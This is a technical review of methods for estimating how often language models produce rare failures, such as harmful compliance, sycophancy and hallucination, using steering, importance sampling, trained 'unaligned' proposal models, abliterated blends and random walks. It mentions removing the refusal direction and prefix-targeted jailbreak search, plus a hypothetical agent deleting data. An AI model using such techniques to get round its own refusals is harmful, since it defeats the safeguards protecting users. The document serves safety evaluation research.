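Angell and colleagues create the altered model by activation steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it generates text. They derive the adjustment by comparing activations on examples with and without the behavior in question, so the model needs no retraining. A stronger adjustment makes the behavior more common but also makes the weights more uneven. Two further changes keep the altered model close to the original:

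- **Mixing.** The next-token probabilities are a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. If the original model's share is α, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α.
- **Switching.** The altered model generates only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, every ratio is exactly 1.

Mixing the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's guarantees that the altered model can produce anything the original can, but it does little to prevent large weights in long completions. With equal shares, each token can multiply the weight by at most 2, which still allows a weight of about 10⁶⁰ over 200 tokens. Switching back to the original model after the first few tokens helps more. If each token written by the altered model multiplies the weight by 1.05, stopping after ten tokens gives a weight of 1.6, compared with 17,000 for all 200. Switching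 should work well when the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses, and less well for behavior that appears only late in an answer.

The strength of the steering, the share α and the switching point all have to be chosen. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation:

1. Take a tenth of the prompts and sample completions from versions of the model with randomly chosen settings.
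2. Have the judge model identify the harmful completions, and give each one its importance weight.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, calculate the weighted average of the log-probability that it gives to these harmful completions.
4. Choose the combination with the highest average.

The weights make the harmful completions represent those that the original model would write, so the chosen version is the one most likely to write them too. The third step only scores existing text, which takes much less compute than generating new completions for every combination. Angell and colleagues then use the same settings for all the prompts. The chosen version had lower error than versions with other steering strengths on every model they tested.

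### Checking the steered estimates

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 completions per request from each altered model, and most of the resulting estimates were close to the reference values from 10,000 ordinary completions. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

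These savings are in the number of samples needed. Mixing requires running both versions of the model for each token, so the saving in computation could be as little as half that.

The references are too noisy to check accuracy at the rare end. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ is expected only once in 10,000 completions, so an estimate that is three times too high or too low could look as good as a correct one. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with a reference of zero, which leaves only about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. Leaving them out creates a stronger form of the selection bias in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. If a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ happens to produce a harmful completion, its reference is at least ten times too high.

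Some of the estimates are far too small to check by counting harmful answers in samples. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², so Phi-4 itself would almost never write the harmful answers that the altered model produced. The true probability of a harmful answer could be much higher, because Phi-4 may be more likely to give other harmful answers that the altered model rarely or never produces. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is exactly zero.

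Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors either. A refusal that the judge wrongly flags can have a weight of 1 or more, because the original model is at least as likely to refuse as the altered one. One such mistake in 1,000 samples adds at least 0.001 to the estimate, which is ten times the probability the method is supposed to measure.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

Angell and colleagues also used the method to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree excessively, and how often they hallucinate, or invent facts. They asked 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. One asks about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", and a hallucinated answer supplies a scientific name and habitat for it.

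GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and coherence. An answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish from a heavily steered model. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

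This is encouraging because the two traits are quite different from answering a harmful request. But the test used only 20 questions per trait, and Angell and colleagues chose questions that produce the behavior often enough for its occurrences to be counted. They note that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing a sycophantic or hallucinated answer, so the method's accuracy on ordinary prompts is still unknown.

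### Iterative Unalignment: training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the behavior, and choosing its settings requires completions in which the behavior occurs. Yang and colleagues avoid both requirements with Iterative Unalignment (IU), which trains the altered model by gradient steps. IU's training objective is a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. The event itself cannot be the objective because almost every completion scores zero, which doesn't show how to change the weights.

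If the event is that a certain token appears in the completion, the surrogate is that token's log-probability, averaged over all positions. Raising the token's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ at every position increases the surrogate by 11.5, even if no sampled completion contains the token yet.

Maximizing the surrogate alone would produce a model that repeats the token constantly, in ways that the original model never would. IU subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. At each position the penalty is

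Σ q(u) · ln( q(u)/p(u) ), summed over every token u in the vocabulary.

Raising a token's probability at one position from 10⁻⁹ to 1% adds a penalty of about 0.15, while raising it to 50% adds about 9.7.

Training consists of 300 rounds:

1. Sample 128 completions from the current altered model, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Calculate the surrogate minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength.
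3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that increases this difference.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights in the batch are more uneven than a chosen target, and lower it if they are less uneven.

Once at least a tenth of the completions in the batch contain the event, the last step uses only the weights of those completions. After training, IU freezes the altered model and samples new completions from it to estimate the event's probability.

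If a fixed λ is too small, the altered model concentrates on a few ways of producing the event, and the estimates are far too low. If λ is too large, the event remains too rare to sample efficiently.

The KL penalty controls the variance of the estimate indirectly. A chi-square divergence would measure the variance directly, but its largest terms come from completions that the altered model seldom produces, so a batch of 128 usually misses them. The KL penalty depends mainly on completions that the model produces often, so it is easier to measure. Neither penalty can restore a way of producing the event that the surrogate leaves out.

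### Reference probabilities without a hit

Yang and colleagues tested IU on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. The prompts were "Once upon a time" and "Tell me a story". Of the 319 events, 246 were Token Presence events, in which one chosen token appears somewhere in the completion. Their probabilities go down to about 10⁻⁹, far too low to measure by counting.

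For Token Presence, a shortcut gives much better references by using the model's next-token probabilities instead of hits. The chance that token v appears is the average, over ordinary completions, of

Σ p(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t before v has appeared.

Every completion contributes a positive number, whether or not it contains v, and the same completions can be used for every token. With 1,024,000 completions, the relative error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 Small (probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁹) and 1.3% for the rarest event on Gemma-2.

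This makes the benchmark unusually trustworthy, but it also means that nobody needs IU for these events. By the same arithmetic, about 5,600 ordinary completions would be enough to estimate the GPT-2 probability with 10% error, without any training. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the shortcut out of the methods they compared, because most events of practical interest don't have one.

The rarest GPT-2 tokens include odd fragments such as "RandomRedditor" and "externalToEVA". Four of the rarest have probabilities between 1.410 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.413 × 10⁻⁹ in completions of ten tokens. These similar values suggest that the model gives all of them the same small probability in almost any context. The probability of a harmful answer is more likely to depend on particular wording earlier in the completion, which could make it harder to estimate.

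### Results for single tokens

Yang and colleagues measured how many samples a method needs for 95% of its repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. Naive sampling needs about 3/p samples for an event of probability p, which gives a 95% chance of at least one hit. Each row of the table shows the geometric mean for ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

| Model and completion length | IU, after training | Naive sampling |
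|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

On GPT-2 Small, IU was on average 1,750, 1,660 and 949 times as efficient as naive sampling for the three lengths, including training time. For ten tokens, IU takes about four minutes on one graphics processor instead of nearly five days. Under stricter accuracy requirements, the average gain stayed above 800-fold at every level Yang and colleagues show.

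Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small at the same length. Yang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary (256,000 tokens compared with 50,257) may be the reason. With only two models, it is hard to tell whether vocabulary, size or training caused the difference.

With just 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 Small averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 15) across 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Here too, a constant guess of 10⁻⁸ would always be within a factor of ten. But most IU estimates have errors smaller than the 95th-percentile error, and drawing more samples reduces the error.

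### Combinations of tokens and a profanity score

IU gained less on more complicated events. On GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues tested ten events that each require three specific tokens to appear in a ten-token completion, either in a fixed order or in any order.

| Rarest event of each kind | Probability | IU samples | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
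| The same tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |

The gains are smaller partly because the events are more common, so counting needs fewer samples. But the combinations are also harder for IU. The any-order event is roughly 100 times as likely as the single-token events in the previous table, yet IU needed about 12 times as many samples for it at the same length. The altered model has to make all six orders more likely by a similar factor.

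For the most common combinations, training took more computation than it saved. For the sequence "the", "was", "and", which has a probability of 0.26%, IU took about 59 times as much computation as counting.

For the remaining 63 events, a simple classifier adds up a profanity score for each token, and the event occurs when the result exceeds a threshold. At the strictest threshold and a length of ten tokens, GPT-2 Small needed 64 samples instead of 34,858, and Gemma-2 needed 384 instead of 47,311. These figures exclude training. If training took as long as Yang and colleagues report for Token Presence, counting would have been slightly faster on both models. The reference values are less precise here, with relative errors of 15% and 18%, because the token shortcut doesn't apply and Yang and colleagues had to count hits.

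### Reinforcing what the search has already found

A simpler way to train an altered model is to sample completions, select those that come closest to the event, and train the model to produce more like them. The classical version of the cross-entropy method does this and multiplies each selected completion's contribution to the training by its importance weight. Yang and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Small, using the same surrogate to score completions and the same number of training samples as IU. The table compares how much more common each method made three of the tokens.

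| Token | Original probability | Reinforcing selected completions | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 times | about 1,000 times |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 times | about 15,000 times |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 times | about 170,000 times |

The reinforced models produced "atten" and "iminary" only once each in 64,000 samples, so those two factors are mostly noise. When Yang and colleagues left the importance weights out of training, the altered model concentrated so strongly on completions it had already seen that the estimates were far too low.

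The surrogate was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how each method uses it. Reinforcement can only make the sampled completions more likely, and almost none of them contain the target token. IU uses the gradient to raise the token's probability at every position, including those where the model sampled a different token. Each of these reinforcement tests used a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

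### Examples, weights and training time

Both groups compare their methods with naive sampling, but nobody has yet run both methods on the same events, so the reported gains of 10 to 20 and more than 800 don't show that IU is the better method. Naive sampling needs more samples as events become rarer, so any method that doesn't will show a larger gain on rarer events. For example, a method that always needed 500 samples to get within a factor of ten would gain 60-fold at a probability of 10⁻⁴ and 60,000-fold at 10⁻⁷.

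Training IU takes as much time as generating about 46,000 ordinary completions on GPT-2 Small and 54,000 on Gemma-2. For an accuracy within a factor of ten, counting therefore takes less time than IU until the probability falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Steering requires no training, and the same settings work for every prompt in a test set. IU requires training a new model for each event, so applying it to all 313 harmful requests with Gemma-2 would take about ten days on one graphics processor, even for completions of only ten tokens.

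Both methods need access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot use either. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only next-token probabilities and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. Some commercial services don't provide even these.

The two methods differ mainly in what the tester must know about the event. Steering needs examples of the behavior, but they can come from other prompts, and a judge model can decide what counts, so it suits broad categories such as harmful advice. IU needs no examples, but the tester has to find a surrogate, and Yang and colleagues have demonstrated this only for events defined by particular tokens. For more complex failures, they suggest using a necessary condition as the surrogate. For example, if the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions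 and deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability that it issues a delete command.

A preliminary test of this idea used an altered model, trained to produce the token "connect", to estimate the probability of events that also required other tokens or that allowed other tokens instead. The estimates were most accurate when the event was "connect" alone, and the error grew as the event became less like the one the model was trained to produce.

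## Rare completions of a fixed prompt: random walks and extrapolation

Activation steering and Iterative Unalignment both estimate the probability of a rare completion with importance weights, each a product over every token the altered model generates. Two other methods from 2026 avoid these products. One takes a random walk through the original model's completions, and the other measures how often the event occurs in a series of less safe models and extrapolates the trend to the original model.

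### Tilting the distribution by a score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply methods from statistical physics to TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Their target events are extreme values of a score, which a program can calculate for any completion. They use two scores:

- The automated readability index is 4.71 times the average number of characters per word, plus half the average number of words per sentence, minus 21.43. A value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student.
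- The log-probability of a completion is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that exact text.

Let p(y) be the probability of completion y under the original model and s(y) its score. Exponential tilting makes high-scoring completions more common:

pₜ(y) = p(y) · exp( t · s(y) ) / Z(t).

The number t sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative t favors low scores, and t = 0 gives the original model. Wu and Hilton's random walk through prompts, MHIS, uses the same form with the target token's logit as the score.

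If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of t moves the mean to 3 + t and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Without a tilt, about one completion in 32,000 has a score above 7, but at t = 4 half of them do. Real scores fit a normal distribution less well, and Dorman and colleagues found that both of their scores were strongly non-Gaussian.

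### Cutting a completion and writing a new ending

Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because the score depends on the whole completion and the model writes one token at a time. Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a form of Metropolis–Hastings that physicists developed for sequences of events in time. Each step changes the current completion as follows:

1. Pick a random position and cut the completion there.
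2. Keep the text before the cut and let the original model write a new ending.
3. Calculate the new score s′ and compare it with the old score s.
4. Accept the new completion with probability min( 1, exp( t · (s′ − s) ) ). Otherwise keep the old one and count it again.

The acceptance rule doesn't contain the model's probabilities, because the original model writes each new ending. The walk therefore proposes each ending as often as the model would produce it, and the rule only has to correct for the tilt. A tester needs no gradients or weights, and needs token probabilities only if the score uses them, so the method can be used on a commercial model if the service lets the tester supply the beginning of an answer.

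The walk changes the beginning of a completion slowly. In a completion of 100 tokens, only about 5% of cuts come early enough to replace the fifth token. Such a cut also discards most of the text that gave the completion its extreme score, and the new ending is usually ordinary, so the walk nearly always rejects the change. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, which could replace an early passage and keep the rest.

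A strong tilt can also trap the walk at a single extreme completion. To reduce this risk, they increase the tilt gradually, so that each stage starts from completions already close to the ones it should sample.

### Joining the runs into one curve

A tilted run shows how common scores are relative to one another, but only within the range it visits. Linking runs whose ranges overlap extends the comparison from ordinary scores to rarer ones.

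Suppose that ordinary sampling gives a score of 6 a probability of 10⁻³ and never produces a score of 10. A run with t = 1 produces 1,000 completions that score 6 and 500 that score 10. The tilt made the higher score e⁴, or about 55, times as common relative to the lower one. Dividing the observed ratio of 500 to 1,000 by e⁴ gives about 0.0092, so the probability of a score of 10 under ordinary sampling is about 9.2 × 10⁻⁶.

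The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) does this for all the runs at once. It pools their completions and gives each one the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σₖ [ αₖ · exp( tₖ · s(y) ) / Z(tₖ) ],

where αₖ is the share of the pooled completions that came from tilt tₖ. (The paper's text gives αₖ as one divided by the number of samples, but its formula for overlap uses the number itself, which is the standard choice.) The unknown constants must satisfy

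Z(tₖ) = the average of w(y) · exp( tₖ · s(y) ) over the pooled completions.

The weights and constants depend on each other, so a program updates them in turn until they stop changing, with Z(0) fixed at 1. The probability that the score falls in a given range is then the average weight over the pool, with the weights of completions outside the range counted as zero.

MHIS needs the same kind of constant but cannot estimate it well for rare events. MBAR estimates a series of constants, each only slightly different from the next, which requires neighboring runs to overlap. Dorman and colleagues measured this overlap as the chance that a completion from one tilt could have come from the next. They set a minimum of 0.03, and all neighboring pairs in their main runs exceeded it.

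### How far the estimates reach

All the main runs continue the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" by 100 tokens at temperature 1. For each score, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions by direct sampling, or about 420 million tokens. They gave the random walks about the same number of tokens, enough for about eight million steps, since a step generates 50 new tokens on average. The walks used ten tilts towards high scores and ten towards low ones, with 400,000 steps at each tilt, divided among ten separate chains.

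They discarded the first tenth of each run. They also discarded every tilt at which the ten chains disagreed too much, as measured by the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1, and they required it to be below 1.1. About seven million completions remained, including 200,000 from direct sampling.

Direct sampling on this scale is expected to miss anything with a probability below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The readability scores it finds extend roughly as far as those of the training stories. The MBAR curve continues well beyond them, to probability densities orders of magnitude lower. On four other prompts, with half as many steps, the walks also reached further than direct sampling, except in the low-readability tail of one prompt, for which the tilts were probably a poor fit.

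Dorman and colleagues computed the error bars with a bootstrap. They drew ten chains at random from their original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the whole curve. They did this 100 times and used the middle 96% of the results as the interval. In the tails, these intervals are much narrower relative to the estimate than the Wilson intervals from direct sampling.

Ten chains are few for a bootstrap. For a plain average of ten normally distributed values, this kind of interval is about a fifth too narrow. A more serious problem is that the bootstrap interval reflects only the differences between the chains. If all ten miss the same kind of completion, every recalculated curve misses it too, and the interval can be narrow even though the estimate is wrong.

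Dorman and colleagues also checked whether the walks had run long enough by comparing estimates from the full runs with estimates from the first half of each run. Most changed little. In the tails, however, some changed by almost as much as the final estimate itself, so the first half had given either nearly zero or about twice the final value. They conclude that the tail estimates may still change substantially but probably have the right order of magnitude. This conclusion is reasonable where the first half gave about twice the final value, but not where it gave nearly zero.

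Many completions in the upper tail also repeat a syllable, as in a story about a friend called "Trurururu" whose name continues with dozens of repeats of "ru". The readability index counts characters per word, so adding one 120-letter word to 80 words of four letters raises it by almost 7 points. The model gives such repetition a fairly high probability once it has started, and strongly tilted chains often got stuck in it. The curve therefore estimates how often the model's text gets a high index, not how often it is too difficult for children.

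### Five tokens with known probabilities

No independent count exists for the far tails of these curves, so Yang and colleagues tested the random walk on events whose probabilities they could verify. Each event was the appearance of one chosen token in a ten-token completion by GPT-2 Small.

Whether a token appears is a yes-or-no score, and Dorman and colleagues warn that tilting by such a score works badly. They recommend a graded surrogate that tends to rise as the event gets closer, such as a count of suspicious words. Yang and colleagues used the surrogate from Iterative Unalignment (IU), which is the target token's log-probability averaged over the ten positions.

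Each estimate used ten chains and ten tilts from 0.1 to 1.0, with 1,219 steps per chain and tilt. With 6,090 direct samples and the starting points, the total was 128,000 completions. By Yang and colleagues' accounting, this took 1.38 times as much computing as an IU estimate, including the training. The table also shows the expected number of hits from 128,000 ordinary completions.

| Token | Reference probability | Expected hits in ordinary sampling | Share of hits in the walk | Estimate from the walk | Estimate from IU |
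|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The walk was accurate for the two most common tokens and recorded no hits for the other three. Yang and colleagues attribute the misses to its local steps. Each step changes only the end of one completion, so the walk has difficulty finding isolated groups of completions in a very large space. They add that chains that fail this way can still pass the Gelman–Rubin test.

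Another possible explanation, based on the first two rows, is that the tilts hardly made the tokens more common. "mere" appeared 1.7 times as often as in ordinary sampling, and "atten" 5.8 times. If the walk had also made "iminary" 5.8 times as common, it would have produced about 1.3 hits on average, so a run with no hits would not have been surprising.

Averaging over ten positions weakens the tilt. If the context at one position makes the target token 1,000 times as likely as usual, the average log-probability rises by 6.9/10 = 0.69, so even the strongest tilt only doubles the frequency of that completion. Dorman and colleagues' rule of thumb sets a maximum tilt of about 0.1 for scores of around 10 in size, and the scores here are at least roughly that large. Yang and colleagues' tilts are therefore not unusually weak, but the rule doesn't seem to suit this score.

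A stronger tilt would lead the walk to contexts where the token is more likely, but the token would still have to be sampled from the original model. If a token has a probability of 10⁻⁸ in every context, 121,900 steps that each sample about five new tokens will produce it 0.006 times on average, however strong the tilt. The rarest tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary may be close to this case. IU avoids the problem because it changes the model that generates the text.

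### What a fair comparison would need

The test shows that the walk with standard settings does not work for every rare event. It is much weaker evidence about the extreme scores for which Dorman and colleagues designed the method. The walk can raise a readability index gradually by making one word slightly longer and then the next, but there are no such intermediate steps towards producing a single token.

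A better test would define the event by a graded score, choose tilts for that score, and check that they overlap. Yang and colleagues' profanity classifier could provide the score, but they did not run the walk on it. Ten-token completions also meet its strictest threshold with a probability of just under 10⁻⁴, which is too high to test the far tail.

Reference probabilities for a rarer score would have to come from counting sampled completions. On TinyStories-8M, getting about 100 hits at a threshold with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would take a billion completions. That is about 240 times as many as Dorman and colleagues drew, but it should be feasible for a model this small. Both methods should also run several times on each event, since Yang and colleagues report only one estimate per token. The compute used for tuning should count for both methods.

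Even then, IU trains a model for only one event, while a set of tilted runs gives a probability for every threshold on the score. A tester who doesn't yet know which threshold matters might prefer the tilted runs for the same compute.

### Blending two models and extending a line

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes Logit Path Extrapolation, a method that requires no hits from the original model and no weights on its completions. It starts from a second version of the model in which the behavior is common. Pernice and Aranguri use Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and an "abliterated" version of it, which lacks the activation direction associated with refusing.

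At each token, both models compute their logits for the text so far, and the program samples the next token from the blend

α · (logits of Qwen 3 4B) + (1 − α) · (logits of the abliterated version).

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the abliterated model at α = 0. Blending exponentially tilts each token's probability, with the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities as the score.

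For one harmful request, the procedure is:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each value, until the blended model complies at least half the time.
2. Go back towards 1, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each value, and stop when none of them complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using the values of α with rates below 50%.
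4. Extend the line to α = 1 and read off the estimate for the original model.

Suppose the blended model complies in 30% of answers at α = 0.6, 9.5% at 0.65, 3% at 0.7 and 0.95% at 0.75. The rate falls by a factor of ten for every 0.1 increase in α, so extrapolating this trend to α = 1 gives a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why the line might be straight

The way the logits combine would produce a line in a very simple case, where one token decides between refusing and complying and only two tokens are possible. The gap between the two tokens' logits would then change linearly with α. This gap is the log odds of complying, which nearly equals the log probability when complying is rare. The two differ near 50%, so the curve bends there.

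No such argument applies to real answers, which have many tokens and can comply in many ways. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings.

The extrapolation could easily fail if the model has a second way of complying. In the example above, suppose that the model also complies in 0.03% of answers at every value of α, for a reason unrelated to the refusal direction. This hardly changes the four measured rates, so the line still gives 3 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate at α = 1 is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 11 times the estimate. As with under-coverage in importance sampling, most failures sampled from the less safe model are of the kind common in that model, so the measurements can miss the kind that dominates at α = 1.

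The extrapolation also magnifies sampling errors. With 100 answers at each α, the lowest rate the fit can use is 1%, so an estimate of 10⁻⁵ is 1,000 times smaller than the lowest possible data point. In the example, finding two compliant answers at α = 0.75 instead of one would multiply the final estimate by 4.6. Stopping at the first α without a hit also biases the estimate. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of samples of 100 contain no hit, and the rest have an average rate of 1.6%. The last point on the line therefore tends to be too high, which makes the line too flat and the estimate too large.

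### Ranking harmful requests

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on the 200 standard harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. They sampled 100,000 answers to each request from Qwen 3 4B at temperature 1 and used GPT-5.4-mini to classify whether each answer complied. They kept the requests with no compliant answers in an initial 100, and divided these into requests with at least one compliant answer among the 100,000 and requests with none. The method had to tell the two groups apart using far fewer answers.

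Their measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random request from the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With 100 answers at every α, Logit Path Extrapolation matched the AUROC of naive sampling with 20 times fewer answers. Using only 10 answers per α for the initial search raised this to 28 times fewer, and the best setting reached 30 times fewer. Each blended answer requires running both models, so the reduction in compute is closer to 15 times.

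AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The result supports using the method to decide which requests to sample more heavily, but it doesn't show that any single estimate is close to the true rate. For requests with enough hits in the 100,000 answers, dividing each estimate by its reference would check this directly. Pernice and Aranguri instead show plots for individual requests, some chosen at random, and don't summarize the errors.

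If anything, the design favors naive sampling. They simulated its hits from the same compliance rates that define the two groups, so it could never record a hit on a request in the second group, the one with no hits. But the groups are uncertain, because a request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of landing in the second group, and false hits from the judge would move other requests out of it.

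Logit Path Extrapolation also had a higher AUROC than importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used a basic form of importance sampling. They sampled whole answers from the abliterated model and weighted them, without the mixing, early switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. Angell and colleagues' version could do considerably better, but nobody has yet compared it with Logit Path Extrapolation on the same requests.

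Extrapolation has one practical advantage over importance sampling, in that it needs only a pass or a fail from each run. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole red-teaming procedure, including conversations with several turns, and measuring how often the attack succeeds against each blended model. This would avoid calculating the probability of every prompt the attacker might write, but no one has tested whether the logarithm of the success rate would still follow a straight line.

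## When search misses rare outputs, and how to notice

Most of the methods so far rely on a search, either for prompts that trigger the target event or for completions in which it occurs. Wu and Hilton point out that estimating a probability by importance sampling is therefore at least as hard as finding a single triggering input. A search can mislead a tester in four ways:

- It finds nothing, although triggers exist.
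- It finds one route to the event (a group of similar triggers or completions) and misses others that are more probable.
- It finds triggers that are too improbable ever to occur in use.
- It looks through a set of inputs that doesn't contain the triggers that matter.

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when the search finds no inputs that produce the output, as often happened with ITGIS and MHIS for the rarest tokens. When the search misses some of the kinds of input that produce the output, the estimate is usually too low. Unlikely inputs that trigger the output barely affect the estimate because their weights are tiny, but they can alarm a tester who only counts successful attacks.

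### Triggers that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton give an extreme case in which search fails but the probability is easy to estimate. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the target event is one particular hash. Nobody knows a much faster way to produce a chosen hash than trying inputs, which would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts. But the possible hashes are all about equally likely, so the probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

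The search fails because changing one token changes about half of the hash's output bits, so an input that gets 255 bits right is no better a starting point than any other. This happens even though triggers are plentiful. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴⁰ strings of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, and about 3 × 10⁶³ of them are triggers for each hash.

The same argument works for less extreme probabilities. If the event requires only the first 40 bits to match, its probability is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, and a search with 65,536 attempts has about a six in 100 million chance of finding a trigger. A tester can at least check the assumption of randomness on a shorter match. If the bits are random, the first ten should match in about 64 of 65,536 runs. If they do, it is reasonable to assume that the other bits are random too.

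The example shows that estimating an output's probability can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. It supports any particular estimator less strongly, because the easy calculation relies on knowing that the model computes a hash. A method that works on a trained model would have to identify such structure without being given it in advance.

### What makes a trigger hard to find

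Ordinary models can cause a milder form of the same difficulty. Suppose a trigger consists of four particular tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. The number of attempts a search needs depends on when the target token's logit starts to rise.

| The target logit rises when | Attempts needed, at most |
|---|---|
| any one token is right | 4,000 |
| both tokens of a pair are right | 2 million |
| all four tokens are right | 10¹² |

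In the first row, the search can find the right token for one position at a time, and gradients save many attempts. In the second, the tokens interact, so the search has to try them in pairs. In the third, gradients don't help because the logit is equally low for every incomplete trigger.

Triggers can also lie in isolated regions. Suppose MHIS has found one trigger, and reaching another requires passing through inputs whose target logit is lower by 14T, where T is the temperature of the search. If the two inputs are otherwise equally likely, the walk accepts about one such step in 1.2 million, so a walk of 65,536 steps will almost certainly stay in the first trigger's region. Yang and colleagues report that a random walk through completions recorded no hits for three of their five test tokens, and they attribute this to isolated regions.

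When the target event depends on a whole answer, the search usually has to optimize a proxy for it. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe this problem in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, based on a contest in which they attacked Llama-2 chat models. The model still refused after most changes to a prompt, so they couldn't tell from the outcome which changes had come closer to success. They therefore searched for prompts that made the answer begin with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The model often began that way and then refused, sometimes partway through the task. A search can therefore meet its own objective without finding any case of the target event.

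### Two routes, one of them missed

A search that finds thousands of hits can be more misleading than one that finds none. Suppose the target event can happen by two routes. Under the input distribution, route A has probability 9 × 10⁻⁷ and route B has probability 10⁻⁷, so p = 10⁻⁶. The search finds route B early and concentrates on it, so its proposal distribution draws B half the time and A once in a million samples.

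Each hit on route B has a weight of 10⁻⁷/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Each hit on route A has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁶ = 0.9, which is 4.5 million times as large. A run of 10,000 samples contains about 5,000 hits on B and will most likely contain none on A.

| Hits on A | Share of runs | Estimate | Apparent relative error | Share × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ |
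| 1 | 0.99% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 8.92 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.005% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 71% | 0.09 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column adds up to 10⁻⁶, so the method is right on average. But 99% of runs give an estimate that is a tenth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 1%, and nearly all the others give one that is 90 times the true value.

The apparent error is so small because the tester calculates it from the same samples, none of which come from route A. The true relative standard error is about 900%, compared with 1,000% for naive sampling with 10,000 runs. The proposal distribution hits half the time but is barely more accurate than naive sampling, because it draws route A only slightly more often than the input distribution does, and route A accounts for 90% of the probability.

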